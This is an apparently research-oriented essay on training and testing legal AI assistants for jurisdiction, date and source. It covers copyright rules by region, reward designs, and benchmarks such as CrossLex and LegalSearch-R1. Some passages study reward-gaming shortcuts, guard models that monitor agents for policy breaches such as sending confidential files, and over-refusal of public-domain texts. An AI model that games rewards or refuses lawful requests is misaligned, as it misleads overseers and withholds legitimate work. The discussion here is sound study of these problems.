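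An operator can deal with much of this without a ban by controlling where each fact comes from. Today's date should come from the system clock, and an author's year of death from the database, so a user's claim about either changes nothing. Staff can check a licence once and record it on the customer's account. The user's purpose is harder to verify, but the rule can limit what a user would gain by misstating it. For example, a critic may need only a paragraph, so a user who claims to be writing a review should not get the whole book.

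### The case for judgement

Rules with conditions let people do what the law allows. A teacher who cannot get a model to print a poem by Keats is missing out on a work in the public domain. Overbroad refusals were common in the 2024 tests and affected some of the best-known books in English.

A fixed ban can also be unfair to people in other countries. If a company bases its ban on American copyright dates, Canadians lose access to books that entered the public domain in Canada years earlier. If it uses the longest term anywhere, the strictest country's law restricts readers everywhere. A company whose American servers make the copy has a legal reason to apply American dates, but it could remove that reason by using servers in Canada.

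The choice should depend on how often the request is lawful, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the system can check the facts.

| Request | Suitable rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Fixed ban everywhere | The harm is extreme and no date or licence changes that |
| A character from a film released this year | Ban with an exception for licensed accounts | Few users have permission, and staff can check who does |
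| The full text of an old novel | Look up the status in each country | The facts are mostly public and many requests are lawful |
| A short quotation in a review | Judgement within a length limit | The purpose matters, and a mistake does little harm |
| An old character on a product | Look up the status, then ask a person | Trademark law depends on how buyers see the product |

The ban on the new film character can last for decades, but it should still have a review date, because the operator might sign a licence next year.

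For the novel, an operator without a rights database may have to begin with a ban. It can narrow the ban in stages, first allowing works that are clearly out of copyright in every country it serves. An English novel from 1859 needs little research if the service provides the original text. The operator can then add works whose copyright status differs between countries.

### Setting rules by region

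An operator can vary a rule by country without writing a separate set of instructions for each one. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting access by the user's location for books with mixed status, and compare this to Netflix, which shows different films in different countries. For two novels, the settings in December 2026 would be:

| User's country | *As I Lay Dying* | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* |
|---|---|---|
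| United States | Allow | Block until 2045 |
| Canada | Allow | Allow from servers outside the United States |
| United Kingdom | Allow | Allow from servers outside the United States |
| Germany | Block until 2033 | Allow from servers outside the United States |

These settings assume that the servers are in a country where the book is out of copyright. A program can read the right row and give the model only the result for the current user. That keeps the prompt short and prevents the model from picking the wrong row. The program can also switch the German entry for Faulkner on 1 January 2033, after checking that the law has not changed.

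The operator must also decide who can change a regional rule. Under the Model Spec, developers who build on OpenAI's models cannot override "root" or "system" rules, but they can add instructions below those levels. OpenAI can use system messages to vary rules between products or groups of users. The ban on Mickey should therefore be a rule that developers can change, because a root rule would apply even to a toy maker with a licence to use Mickey.

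The Model Spec states that regional adaptations of OpenAI's own consumer products should not override any principle above the lowest level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception is necessary for copyright, but its wording would also cover a law that bans criticism of a government. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially when they could affect basic human rights.

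Other operators can make the same promise in the refusal. For example, "I can't provide this book in Germany, where it is under copyright until the end of 2032" gives the user a reason, a place and a date. Like a scope statement, it lets the user correct a wrong country or date.

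## Training models to check place, date and source

A rule that depends on a book's copyright status works only if the model looks up that status. Developers can teach a model more law or train it to check the law by finding the place and date a question concerns, retrieving the text that applied, and comparing that text with the facts.

Legal facts learned in training go out of date, but the steps for checking them change little. When Germany relaxed the formal requirements for a tenant's objection in 2025, a model that already asked where the flat was and looked up the law in force on the date of the tenant's email would have needed no retraining.

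Facts learned in training still help, because a model that has never seen section 574b may not search for it. A model that knows more law also depends less on search. On Thai court cases, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that a dated search tool raised Claude Fable 5.1's score only from 7.40 to 7.78 out of 10, but raised the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which knew much less Thai law, from 3.79 to 6.39. A sensible approach is for models to use learned facts to decide where to look and to base the answer on the retrieved text.

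### A recipe for training data

A developer can teach a model to check details by taking one set of facts, changing a single detail at a time, and attaching the right answer and its source to each version. Because the versions are otherwise identical, the model must pay attention to the changed detail to get them all right.

Suppose a small press asks, "May I print the text of *Winnie-the-Pooh* here today?" Each version of the question comes with the same web page from November 2026, which correctly lists the text as under copyright in the United Kingdom. The table gives a made-up reward for each response.

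| Place and date of the question | "Yes" | "No" | Asks for the country | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 15 December 2026 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Leeds, 15 January 2027 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Toronto, 15 December 2026 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| No place, 15 December 2026 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The page is correct for the Leeds press in December but out of date from 1 January, when the British copyright ended. For the Toronto press, it covers the wrong country, and the text has been out of copyright in Canada since 2007. A model that checks the place, the date and the page scores 1 every time, while a model that always gives the same response averages at most 0.1.

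A correct answer should earn the full point only if it also cites a source that supports it, such as the British copyright term of life plus 70 years and Milne's death in 1956. Without a source, it could earn 0.5. If unsupported answers earned the full point, lucky guesses would score as well as sound answers, which is a serious problem for yes-or-no questions. When the question doesn't specify a place, an answer that states which country it assumes could also earn 0.5.

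The training data also need to include changes that don't affect the answer. If the press moves from Leeds to Bristol, or asks a day earlier in December, the answer stays the same. A model trained only on changes that affect the answer might learn to change its answer whenever any detail changes.

A database of dated records could supply many of these examples. For each amendment, a program could write two questions, one dated the day before the amendment took effect and one dated the day after. People would still have to check the questions, since Prior and colleagues rejected more than half of the model-written questions they reviewed.

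### Shortcuts and how to block them

Training reinforces any habit that scores well, including habits that have nothing to do with law. Always asking for the country scores low in the table because only one version in four omits it. If half the versions omitted it, the same habit would average 0.4. The training data should therefore leave out the place about as often as real users do, or the reward should penalize needless questions more heavily.

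A model may overuse "it depends" because that answer is never false. A small penalty in training ranks it below a correct answer but above a wrong one, so the model still has an incentive to hedge when it cannot find out.

A model's bias toward the newest text is harder to spot, because it gives the right answer to most questions about the present. The training data need roughly as many cases under superseded law as under current law, and the model should be given both versions in the documents. But if every question that mentions a year needs the old text, the model may learn to choose the old text whenever it sees a year. Some questions with past dates should therefore be answered by provisions that have not changed since.

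Supplied documents need the same care. If they are always out of date, the model learns to ignore them, so the example includes one case where the page is correct. If the reward counts only the correct sources in an answer, the model can score well by citing everything it finds, so the reward should also penalize wrong citations.

### SafeWorld: rules for fifty countries

In *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train models on rules that differ by country. They had GPT-4 Turbo write cultural norms and laws for the 50 most populous countries, then checked them with search-equipped models and human annotators. They kept 7,447 norms, such as not giving a green hat as a present in China, and 6,652 laws and policies.

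They used these to write questions that call for four kinds of response. If the user describes breaking a local rule, the model should point out the rule. If the user names no country, it should cover the places where the behaviour could cause trouble. It should answer harmless questions normally, and refuse questions that compare cultures or legal systems or impose one group's rules on another. That last category would be too broad for a legal assistant, which must be able to compare German and Austrian tenancy law.

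The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, one good and one bad, to make the good one more likely relative to the bad one. In 26,382 of their 45,746 pairs, the bad response was of the wrong kind, such as a normal answer where the user needed a warning. In the other 19,364, it was of the right kind but cited a wrong rule.

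The table shows results on 2,342 test questions, in rounded percentages. The trained model has 7 billion parameters, which makes it small.

| Model | Right kind of response | Expected rules mentioned | Cited rules confirmed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 30 | 56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29 | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given the expected rules | 33 | 51 | 57 |
| Trained model | 47 | 52 | 63 |
| Trained only on wrong-kind pairs | 52 | 47 | 56 |
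| Trained only on wrong-rule pairs | 39 | 37 | 68 |

Answering every question normally would have produced the right kind of response about 31% of the time, and the two GPT-4 models did worse than that. Giving GPT-4 Turbo the expected rules barely helped it choose how to respond. The trained model did much better, even though the researchers had removed training questions about any rule in the test, so it had evidently learned something about how to respond that applied beyond the rules it was trained on.

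The last two rows show that each kind of bad example teaches a different skill. A developer using the recipe above would want some bad examples that fail to ask or warn, and others that cite the wrong country's law or the wrong version of a law.

The trained model did not do better on every measure. Only 15% of the rules it cited were among the expected ones, compared with 16% for GPT-4 Turbo. The training also covered place but not date, so any law the model memorised will become outdated, as other learned facts do.

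### CrossLex: the same facts under three legal systems

Later work has moved from general norms to specific laws with cited sources. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains sets of facts that mention no country, each paired with the answer and legal source under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the minor's legal representative may have to consent beforehand or approve it later.

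To teach small models to check place, the researchers trained them on 70% of the data using LoRA adapters. The trained models cited sources much better and still got most answers right. Some matched or beat much larger commercial models on a score that gives credit for citations only when the answer is also correct. Retrieval without training improved that score only a little, because a model can find the right provision and still attach it to the wrong country.

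Yang and colleagues kept all questions about one set of facts on the same side of the split between training and test data, so no test case appeared in training. But the 385 sets of facts cover only 55 legal issues, with seven sets for each. Nearly every issue in the test presumably also appeared in training, so a model could do well by memorising which provision each country applies to each issue, and those citations would go out of date. To show that the models had learned to check, a test would need issues absent from the training data.

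### When legal training stops a model from searching

Training on legal text can also make a model worse at checking. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared nine models further trained on Thai or legal text with related models that were not. The table shows scores out of 10 for the five larger pairs, with the original model's score before each arrow. The search tool returned the law in force on the date of the decision.

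| Further-trained model | Score from memory | Score with search tool | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 1.15 → 1.66 | 1.62 → 2.45 | 2.9 → 4.7 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | 2.05 → 2.04 | 3.23 → 2.88 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | 3.18 → 2.96 | 5.48 → 5.10 | 17.6 → 16.6 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.23 → 1.18 | 1.45 → 0.87 | 2.9 → 0 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 3.08 → 2.91 | 4.80 → 5.43 | 10.3 → 16.1 |

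None of the five models showed noticeably more legal knowledge afterwards. The smaller SEA-LION model scored half a point higher from memory, but it still cited almost none of the sections that the courts had relied on. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped searching, and about a fifth of the sections it cited did not exist. It also did worse when the researchers gave it the right sections, so the lack of searching explains only part of its decline.

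By contrast, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal improved in roughly the way that training in procedure should improve a model. It recalled slightly less law from memory than the original model, but it searched more and applied supplied sections better, scoring 6.48 instead of 5.89.

The other four models each have 8 billion parameters, and the comparison model of that size, Qwen3-8B, never searched either. Two of the four scored about half a point higher than Qwen3-8B when answering from memory. One of them, Pathumma, averaged 2.8 searches per case but scored lower with the search tool than without it, so searching helps only if the model can use what it finds.

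These comparisons are between finished products whose makers used different data and methods, so they do not show what caused each change. A different prompt might also have restored the searches. Still, a developer who trains a model on legal text should count how often it searches before and after training. Including examples of searching in the training data may help prevent a drop, though this comparison did not test that.

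### Policies that a model reads at run time

If a model learns to apply whatever written policy it receives, an operator can change the policy without retraining. For example, the operator could lower the limit on quoting protected books from 160 characters to 100, and the model would apply the new limit from the next request.

Researchers have tested this mainly on guard models, which check the behaviour of another AI system. *DynaGuard* (2025) trained one to judge conversations against rules written by the user. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that use tools, with training data much like the recipe above. In some examples the researchers kept the agent's actions and changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, and in others they kept the policy and changed the actions. They also reordered and renumbered rules, which should not change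 which ones the agent broke.

Whether an agent has broken a policy can depend on the policy's wording. If an agent tries to send a confidential file and the transfer fails, it has broken a rule against attempting to send such files but not a rule against sending them.

Feng and colleagues gave partial credit for partly correct answers. A fully correct list of broken rules earns 1 and an unreadable answer earns −1. When the list contains the wrong rules, the reward is

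−0.5 + *F* + 0.25 × *S*

where *F* measures how well the list matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and *S* does the same but also takes order into account. If an agent broke two rules and the guard names only one, *F* and *S* are both 2/3 and the reward is about 0.33. Naming neither earns −0.5, and naming both in order, followed by one that the agent did not break, earns 0.5. Longer answers lose up to 0.05.

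A legal version could treat citations the same way. Answering a question about an old commercial lease in Germany requires both the provision on form and the transitional rule in the Introductory Act. A model that found only one would receive a smaller reward than a model that found both.

The 4-billion-parameter guard correctly judged whether an agent had broken any rule in 89% of cases in the researchers' own test, compared with 59% for the model they started from. On *DynaGuard*'s conversation test, it scored 72% and the best *DynaGuard* model scored 80%. That *DynaGuard* model scored 64% on the agent test. Each guard did better on the kind of data it was trained on, so an operator should not expect a guard trained on safety policies to apply copyright rules equally well.

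These guards are given the policy they have to apply, but a legal AI system often has to choose the law first. *RePolicy* (2026) comes closer to this task by training a guard to choose the policy as well. The guard receives a library that contains the applicable policy, unrelated policies and decoys. It picks one, reads the full text and then judges the agent's behaviour. The training rewards both the choice and the judgement. A developer could build a similar library from the laws of different countries and periods.

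### Rewarding a model for legal search

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to search by letting it try and rewarding good results. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* applied this method to dated legal questions, producing the search agent LegalSearch-R1, whose queries mentioned dates far more often than those of similar agents. The agent started from a 7-billion-parameter model and trained on 3,584 questions about Chinese law, of which 2,104 mentioned a year. It could search the web, open pages and use a database of 16 statutes in all their historical versions.

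For each question, the agent makes eight attempts. Each earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong or badly formatted. The training then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6, so training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If queries that include the year find the right version more often, the model learns to include the year more often. Over 112 training steps, the number of dated queries rose from about 100 to more than 250, although dates were not part of the reward.

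One test question is about a couple who made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarised will in 2002 and an audio recording in 2004, the year they both died. Under the law at the time, a recording could not override a notarised will, but since 2021 the latest will has prevailed. The agent learned of the change from a web search, retrieved the old provision from the database and correctly chose the notarised will.

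LegalSearch-R1 averaged 55.9 points out of 100 over seven tasks. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 50.6 without search, and the best rival search agent trained on the same questions averaged 39.2. One task was to recite an article of law as it stood on a given date, which is easy for a model with a database of old statutes. Without that task, the averages are about 49, 48 and 37, so LegalSearch-R1 roughly equals DeepSeek-V3.2 but still clearly beats the rival agent. The rival had no statute database, so training alone does not explain LegalSearch-R1's lead over it.

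The questions also made the date fairly easy to find, often by stating the year. A user who writes "after my divorce" gives the agent much less information about the date. The training covered only one country's statutes.

Rewarding only the final answer also teaches the model nothing when all eight attempts fail, because they all get the same reward, even if one of them found the right statute and misread it. *LegalEvolver* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed attempts at the same case, turns the differences into written criteria for a good query, and rewards each query that addresses the open legal issue. A criterion such as "the query includes the relevant date" would suit the recipe here.

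Researchers also disagree about when a model should search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes several systems that learn to search only when necessary, which saves time and money. *LRAS* (2026) applies this approach to law with an agent that first judges whether it knows enough to answer. LegalSearch-R1's instructions instead forbid it to rely on anything it has not looked up. The stricter rule is safer for law that may have changed, because a model cannot tell from memory that a statute was amended after the model was trained. Letting the model decide makes more sense for stable matters, such as what "negligence" means.

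### What researchers have tested

None of these experiments combines all the parts of the recipe.

| Part | Evidence from training |
|---|---|
| Same facts, different country | Tested on law by Yang and colleagues, probably without new legal issues |
| Same provision, different date | Tested on Chinese statutes in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* |
| Changes that make no difference | Tested on safety policies by Feng and colleagues |
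| Missing country | Yin and colleagues trained a model to cover several countries, but not to ask |
| Partial credit for sources | Feng and colleagues tested it for broken rules; for legal citations it is a proposal |
| Supplied source out of date | Proposal |

The main argument for teaching procedure, that it keeps working after the law changes, is also untested. To test this, a developer would have to train a model, wait for new amendments, add them to the database and check whether the model applies them without further training.

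## Testing whether a model gets place and date right

A developer who trains a model to check place, date and source needs a way to test whether it does. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key. Most legal benchmarks are unsuitable for this because their answer keys don't account for changes in the law.

### Answer keys that ignore the date

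In October 2026 Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. The answer keys of 44 cite statutes, at least in part. Only 10 benchmarks give a date for every question, and only 9 record which version of a statute the answer relies on. The researchers conclude that none of the 53 grades a model on the version of a statute.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. Li and colleagues asked models directly which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date. In their study of China's Civil Code, Huang, Zhou and colleagues gave credit for a provision only if the model cited the version the court had used. Both are among the nine, but they are specialised tests of timing. A developer who relies on a general legal benchmark gets a score that includes no such check.

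Answer keys also go out of date. After two years, 2.3% of the citations in the Thai group's earlier benchmark were outdated. One of them is to the section on the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand raised from 17 to 18 in 2025. A model that gives the new age is right but would be marked wrong under the old key. The group tried to avoid this problem in a companion set on tax by choosing only recent rulings that matched the current Revenue Code. None of those citations is outdated yet, but the restriction left only 50 questions.

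LawBench, a benchmark of Chinese law, has the same problem. One of its tasks is to recite an article of a statute, and its answer key uses texts from before September 2023. In *PoliLegalLM*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that models with newer training data could lose points for correctly reciting the current article. They removed the questions whose answers had been wrong from the start and added "as of September 2023" to the rest. The fixed date keeps the answer key correct, but the task now also tests whether a model remembers superseded law. Scores on the repaired version are therefore not comparable with scores on the original.

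### Matching conclusions to countries

*CrossLex*, the source of the training experiment on Chinese, Californian and German law, is mainly a benchmark. Yang and colleagues turned its 385 sets of facts into 6,149 questions of three kinds. In the first, the model gets the facts and a single jurisdiction and chooses the right conclusion. In the second, each option gives a conclusion for each of the three jurisdictions, and the model chooses the option that is right for all three. In the third, a matching task, the model gets a list of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction.

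The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts a correct match only to the extent that the model also cited the right sources.

| Model | One jurisdiction | Choose the combination | Match all three | Match, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 34.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 32.1 |
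| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 8.0 |

A model can choose the right combination without knowing the law of all three places. In the example of the 16-year-old who buys an online membership, a model that knows only Californian law can eliminate every wrong option if each one contains a mistake about California. In the matching task, that model would still have to decide which conclusion belongs to China and which to Germany, and these are easy to confuse because both depend on the approval of a parent or guardian. Yang and colleagues call the difference between scores on the two tasks a "binding gap".

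The gap is real for some models, but it may be smaller than the table suggests for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that swaps two countries' conclusions still gets the third right. If all of GPT-5.6's failures had been swaps, it would have given about 62% of countries the right conclusion. The actual figure was about 48%, so in most failures it got every country wrong. Qwen3.7-Max's failures look more like swaps, usually with at least one country right.

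The question selection also raises doubts. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed on the answer and its sources. It would be odd if the next models from the same two companies could not solve more than half of the matching questions. Trouble with the answer format might explain part of the failure. The selection also helps explain why nearly every model scores close to 100% on the two easier tasks, since it removed questions that confused the checking models.

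Even so, the matching task is closer to what a legal assistant does when a user asks it to compare countries. The scores for sources are also a reason for caution, because Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the table, lost almost half its credit when citations counted toward the score.

### Altered legal texts

Molfetta and colleagues tested models on links between EU acts with 1,127 multiple-choice questions, about 161 for each of seven kinds of link. The questions draw on 880 pairs of documents from 1953 to 2025. Each model answered from memory, then with the two true documents, then with altered ones. The instructions allowed it to disregard documents that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

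| Model | From memory | With true documents | With altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

With altered documents, most models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the false text led them to particular wrong answers. The effect was especially strong for implicit repeal, where a new act displaces an old one without naming it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.8% of those questions correctly with the true documents and 4.7% with the altered ones. Even with only a fifth of the text altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored about 36%, well below the 54% it scored from memory.

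Molfetta and colleagues argue that models defer to false sources more in law than in medicine, but the evidence varies by model. On medical questions with altered background text, GPT-OSS 120B still scored 54.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18.8%.

It is also debatable whether a model should reject the altered text. Legislatures change dates and exceptions, so an altered date in an official-looking text may look exactly like a genuine amendment. If a model always trusted its memory over the text, it would apply outdated rules whenever the law had changed. A fairer test would give the model a way to discover the problem, such as an old publication date on the page or a tool for looking up the official text.

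Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that they partly measure skill at spotting the likely option. On law questions, models often scored higher when they saw only the answer options than when they saw the question but the right option was missing.

### Cases before and after a change

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the outcome of a court case after a statute changes. It sorted the changes into 31 types and found that five leading models had significant trouble responding to them. The types matter because a model may handle a higher fine correctly but miss a new exception, and an overall score would not show the difference.

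*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) shows that an average score can obscure large differences in performance. In one task, the model reads a summary of a real Korean judgment and a description of how the law changed. It is then given four combinations of when the act and the trial took place, and chooses the one that would lead a court to the same conclusion. Some judgments applied the old law and others the new.

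| Model and reasoning effort | Old law governs | New law governs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5, low | 42.7% | 74.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% | 31.0% |

GPT-5 at minimal effort averaged 32.7%, only slightly better than chance, but its results differed sharply depending on which law governed. It did far better than chance when the new law applied and almost always failed when the old law did, which is the pattern recency bias would produce.

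A little more reasoning helped a great deal on the Korean questions but rarely helped in the Chinese study. One likely reason is that the Korean questions describe the change, so the model only has to work out its effect, while in the Chinese cases the model had to think of the change on its own.

Only 8 of the 100 Korean questions concern amended statutes. The others concern laws the Constitutional Court struck down and precedents the Supreme Court reversed, so the set complements the German and French tests, which cover only statutes. The set is small, though, and Jung and colleagues built it from just 54 judgments.

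### Questions with missing information

A test of place should include questions that don't name a place. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron and colleagues failed an answer if it assumed American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question pointed to the United States. The failure rate was 9.1% without web search and 13.1% with it, and only one of the three models improved significantly with search.

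The questions were all in English, and only 247 of the 3,077 were about law, so the rate for legal questions could be quite different. The check also looks for only one wrong assumption, so an answer would pass if it assumed English law without saying so, or if it was too vague to be useful. The check works better alongside an audit like Wang and Suresh's, which recorded whichever country an answer assumed.

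Jung and colleagues tested the related skill of noticing that a necessary provision is missing. They gave models questions from a Korean legal aid service, along with all, some or none of the statutes needed to answer them. The model had to choose which statute was still missing or reply that it needed nothing more. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low increased its accuracy from 88.5% to 97.3% when it had all the statutes it needed, but reduced it from 71.7% to 65.1% when part of the law was missing. More reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to fill the gap from memory. Developers should therefore test how a model handles missing information at the reasoning setting that users will get.

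The language of a question can also affect the result. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and reports separate scores for questions whose answer depends on the country, such as those on speed limits and voting ages. The best models answered about 76% to 78% of these correctly in the original language. After translation into English, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each lost about 8 points, more than they lost on questions with the same answer everywhere. Translation may have removed a clue to the country. Translating a legal test into English could therefore change what it measures.

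Gemini 3.5 Flash did best overall, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of those. An operator with users in Portugal and Kenya should test on questions from each country.

### The present level on Thai law

The most recent ranking comes from Akarajaradwong and colleagues, who compared 33 models on 500 Thai court cases as of 13 November 2026. The models could search the law in force on the date of each decision. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 7.78 out of 10, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 7.68 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 7.55. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.28. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model with 6.39, and the weakest models scored below 1.

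On the Thai Bar Council's scale, 7 or 8 points means a correct verdict with good reasoning, and an answer with the wrong verdict gets at most 4. The best models are therefore good at this task but still make mistakes. Most of the leading models had one attempt per case, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. Among the top models, price varies much more than quality. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 13 cents per case and Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $1.74.

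Narcotics was among the three hardest of the benchmark's 17 areas of law. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases, the court had applied law that Thailand has since repealed, so a model that relied on the current code would have gotten those cases wrong.

The ranking leaves out much of what a legal assistant has to do. It covers only one country, and every question states the place and date. The search software picks the version of the law, so a model can score well without being able to choose the right one. No question tests whether the model refuses a lawful request. The score also reflects general legal skill, so a model could gain points by reasoning better without handling dates any better.

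The test questions are secret, but they come from court decisions, and some of those decisions may be in a model's training data. That could account for part of the 7.40 that Claude Fable 5.1 scored from memory alone.

### A test set for place and date

A developer can fill these gaps with questions based on known legal changes and differences between countries. Most of the examples in the table use rules from earlier sections.

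| What it tests | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Paired dates | A tenant in Germany objects to a notice by email on 20 December 2024, or on 20 January 2025. Does the form suffice? | No; yes |
| Days around a change | A German police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver without asking the judge on duty, on 23 or 24 August 2017. Is the order lawful? | No; yes |
| Paired jurisdictions | On 15 December 2026 a press in Leeds, or in Toronto, wants to print the text of *Winnie-the-Pooh*. May it? | No; yes |
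| Missing place | Someone asks in German whether an email is enough to object to a landlord's notice. | Ask where the flat is, or state the country assumed |
| Repealed law | Which act governed the expropriation of land in Thailand in 2010? | The Expropriation Act of 1987, since repealed |
| Misleading source | A press in Toronto wants to print Lester Pearson's writings in December 2026. The supplied page is from early 2022 and gives Canada's old copyright term. | No, not before 2043 |
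| Lawful request | A reader asks for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. | Provide it |
| Change without effect | The press in Leeds moves to Bristol. | Same answer as before |

A test should include several questions set in the days around a change. For the blood-sample rule, a question set on 20 August 2017 will catch a system that stored the date of the act instead of the date the change took effect.

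As in training data, each trap also needs a counterpart where the opposite behaviour is right. The question that omits the place should be paired with one that gives the flat's location, the misleading source with a page that gives the current Canadian rule, and the public-domain passage with one from a novel still under copyright.

Test designers can easily forget to include changes that have no effect. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) includes both changes that should alter a legal prediction and changes that should not in its tests on Chinese cases. Amendments that only reword a provision are a good source of the second kind.

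The developer should run the set on the complete system, including its search tool and instructions, and log the texts it retrieves. If the system gives the wrong answer about the tenant's email, the developer can check the log to see whether the system misread the old version or never found it.

### Why pairs need a joint score

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The facts are the same within each pair, but one question falls under the old law and the other under the new law, and the answers differ. A model that always applies current law scores 50% if each question counts separately, and 0% if a pair counts only when both answers are right. The second score describes its handling of dates much better.

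| Model | Score by question | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies current law | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses yes or no at random | 50% | 25% |
| Right on all new-law questions and 60 old-law questions | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong on both questions in 20 pairs, otherwise right | 80% | 80% |
| Checks the date every time | 100% | 100% |

The pair score can't be higher than the score on the weaker side. If the Korean questions had formed pairs, GPT-5 at minimal effort could have got at most 5.3% of the pairs right, despite its average of 32.7%.

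The same method works for place. With three jurisdictions, the developer can require all three answers to be right, as Yang and colleagues do in their matching task. If the questions are yes-or-no, a model that guesses at random would get all three right only one time in eight.

Pairs where the answer should stay the same need a separate score, because a model that changes its answer too readily could score very well on pairs where the answer should change. For example, a developer might report that a model got 85% of the pairs right when the answer should change and 97% when it should stay the same.

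Pair scores are less precise than single-question scores because 200 questions make only 100 pairs. At a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 pairs and about 5 points with 400. One mistake in the answer key also spoils a whole pair. The separate scores for old and new law are therefore worth reporting next to the pair score, and they also show in which direction a model errs.

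A high pair score doesn't show how often a system will be right in use, because the test questions are chosen to depend on date or place and many real questions don't. To estimate the everyday error rate, the developer also needs a random sample of users' questions.

### Grading the answers

A program can check a yes-or-no answer, a section number and a date, so only the reasoning needs a grader. An amended section usually keeps its number, so the question should also ask the model to quote the words of the provision that decide the case, which a program can compare with the version in force.

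Most large tests use AI models to grade answers, because expert time is expensive. Taking the middle grade of three models from different companies, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues do, reduces the effect of one grader being too generous, for instance to models from its own company, but does not help if all three make the same mistake. An AI grader biased towards new law could mark a correct answer under old law as wrong, so its input needs to include the expected answer and the version of the law in force on the date in question.

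Ceron and colleagues compared their grader with human labels on 222 answers. When the grader reported a failure, it was right 87% of the time, but it found only 75% of the failures. These figures cover all of their checks together. If they also hold for the check on American assumptions, the true failure rate without search is about 10.6%, a little higher than the reported 9.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader would flag 91, of which about 79 would be real failures, and those 79 would be three quarters of a total of about 106.

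The two human annotators agreed only moderately at first and had to discuss their differences. A developer should report how often annotators agree with each other as well as with the grader, since a grader cannot be much more reliable than the labels used to check it.

### Expert checks

An expert has to confirm the answer key before anyone uses it. With a rejection rate like the one in Prior and colleagues' study, a developer who needs 400 pairs of AI-written questions should probably draft at least 1,000.

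Yang and colleagues assigned two legally trained reviewers to each question, based on jurisdiction. The reviewers independently checked whether the answer was right, whether the source supported it and whether the wrong options were plausible but clearly wrong. Yang and colleagues used the official sources to settle disagreements. Jung and colleagues consulted a law professor and a practising lawyer. When the text of the law did not make clear how an old and a new rule applied, they looked for a Supreme Court case with the same sequence of events.

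AI models can save experts time by finding faulty questions, but they should not decide which questions stay. If a developer keeps only the questions on which several models agree, and those models share a bias towards current law, the developer will discard the questions that expose the bias. Sending every disagreement to a lawyer is safer.

Some questions have no settled answer, such as which liability limit applies to a German merger check in autumn 2021. For these, the answer key can accept any answer that gives both amounts and explains the doubt. Jung and colleagues left such questions out to keep their key reliable, but this rewards models that always sound certain.

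### Keeping the key current

Each question should have a dated record, as facts in a legal database do, so that a program can find the questions a new act might affect.

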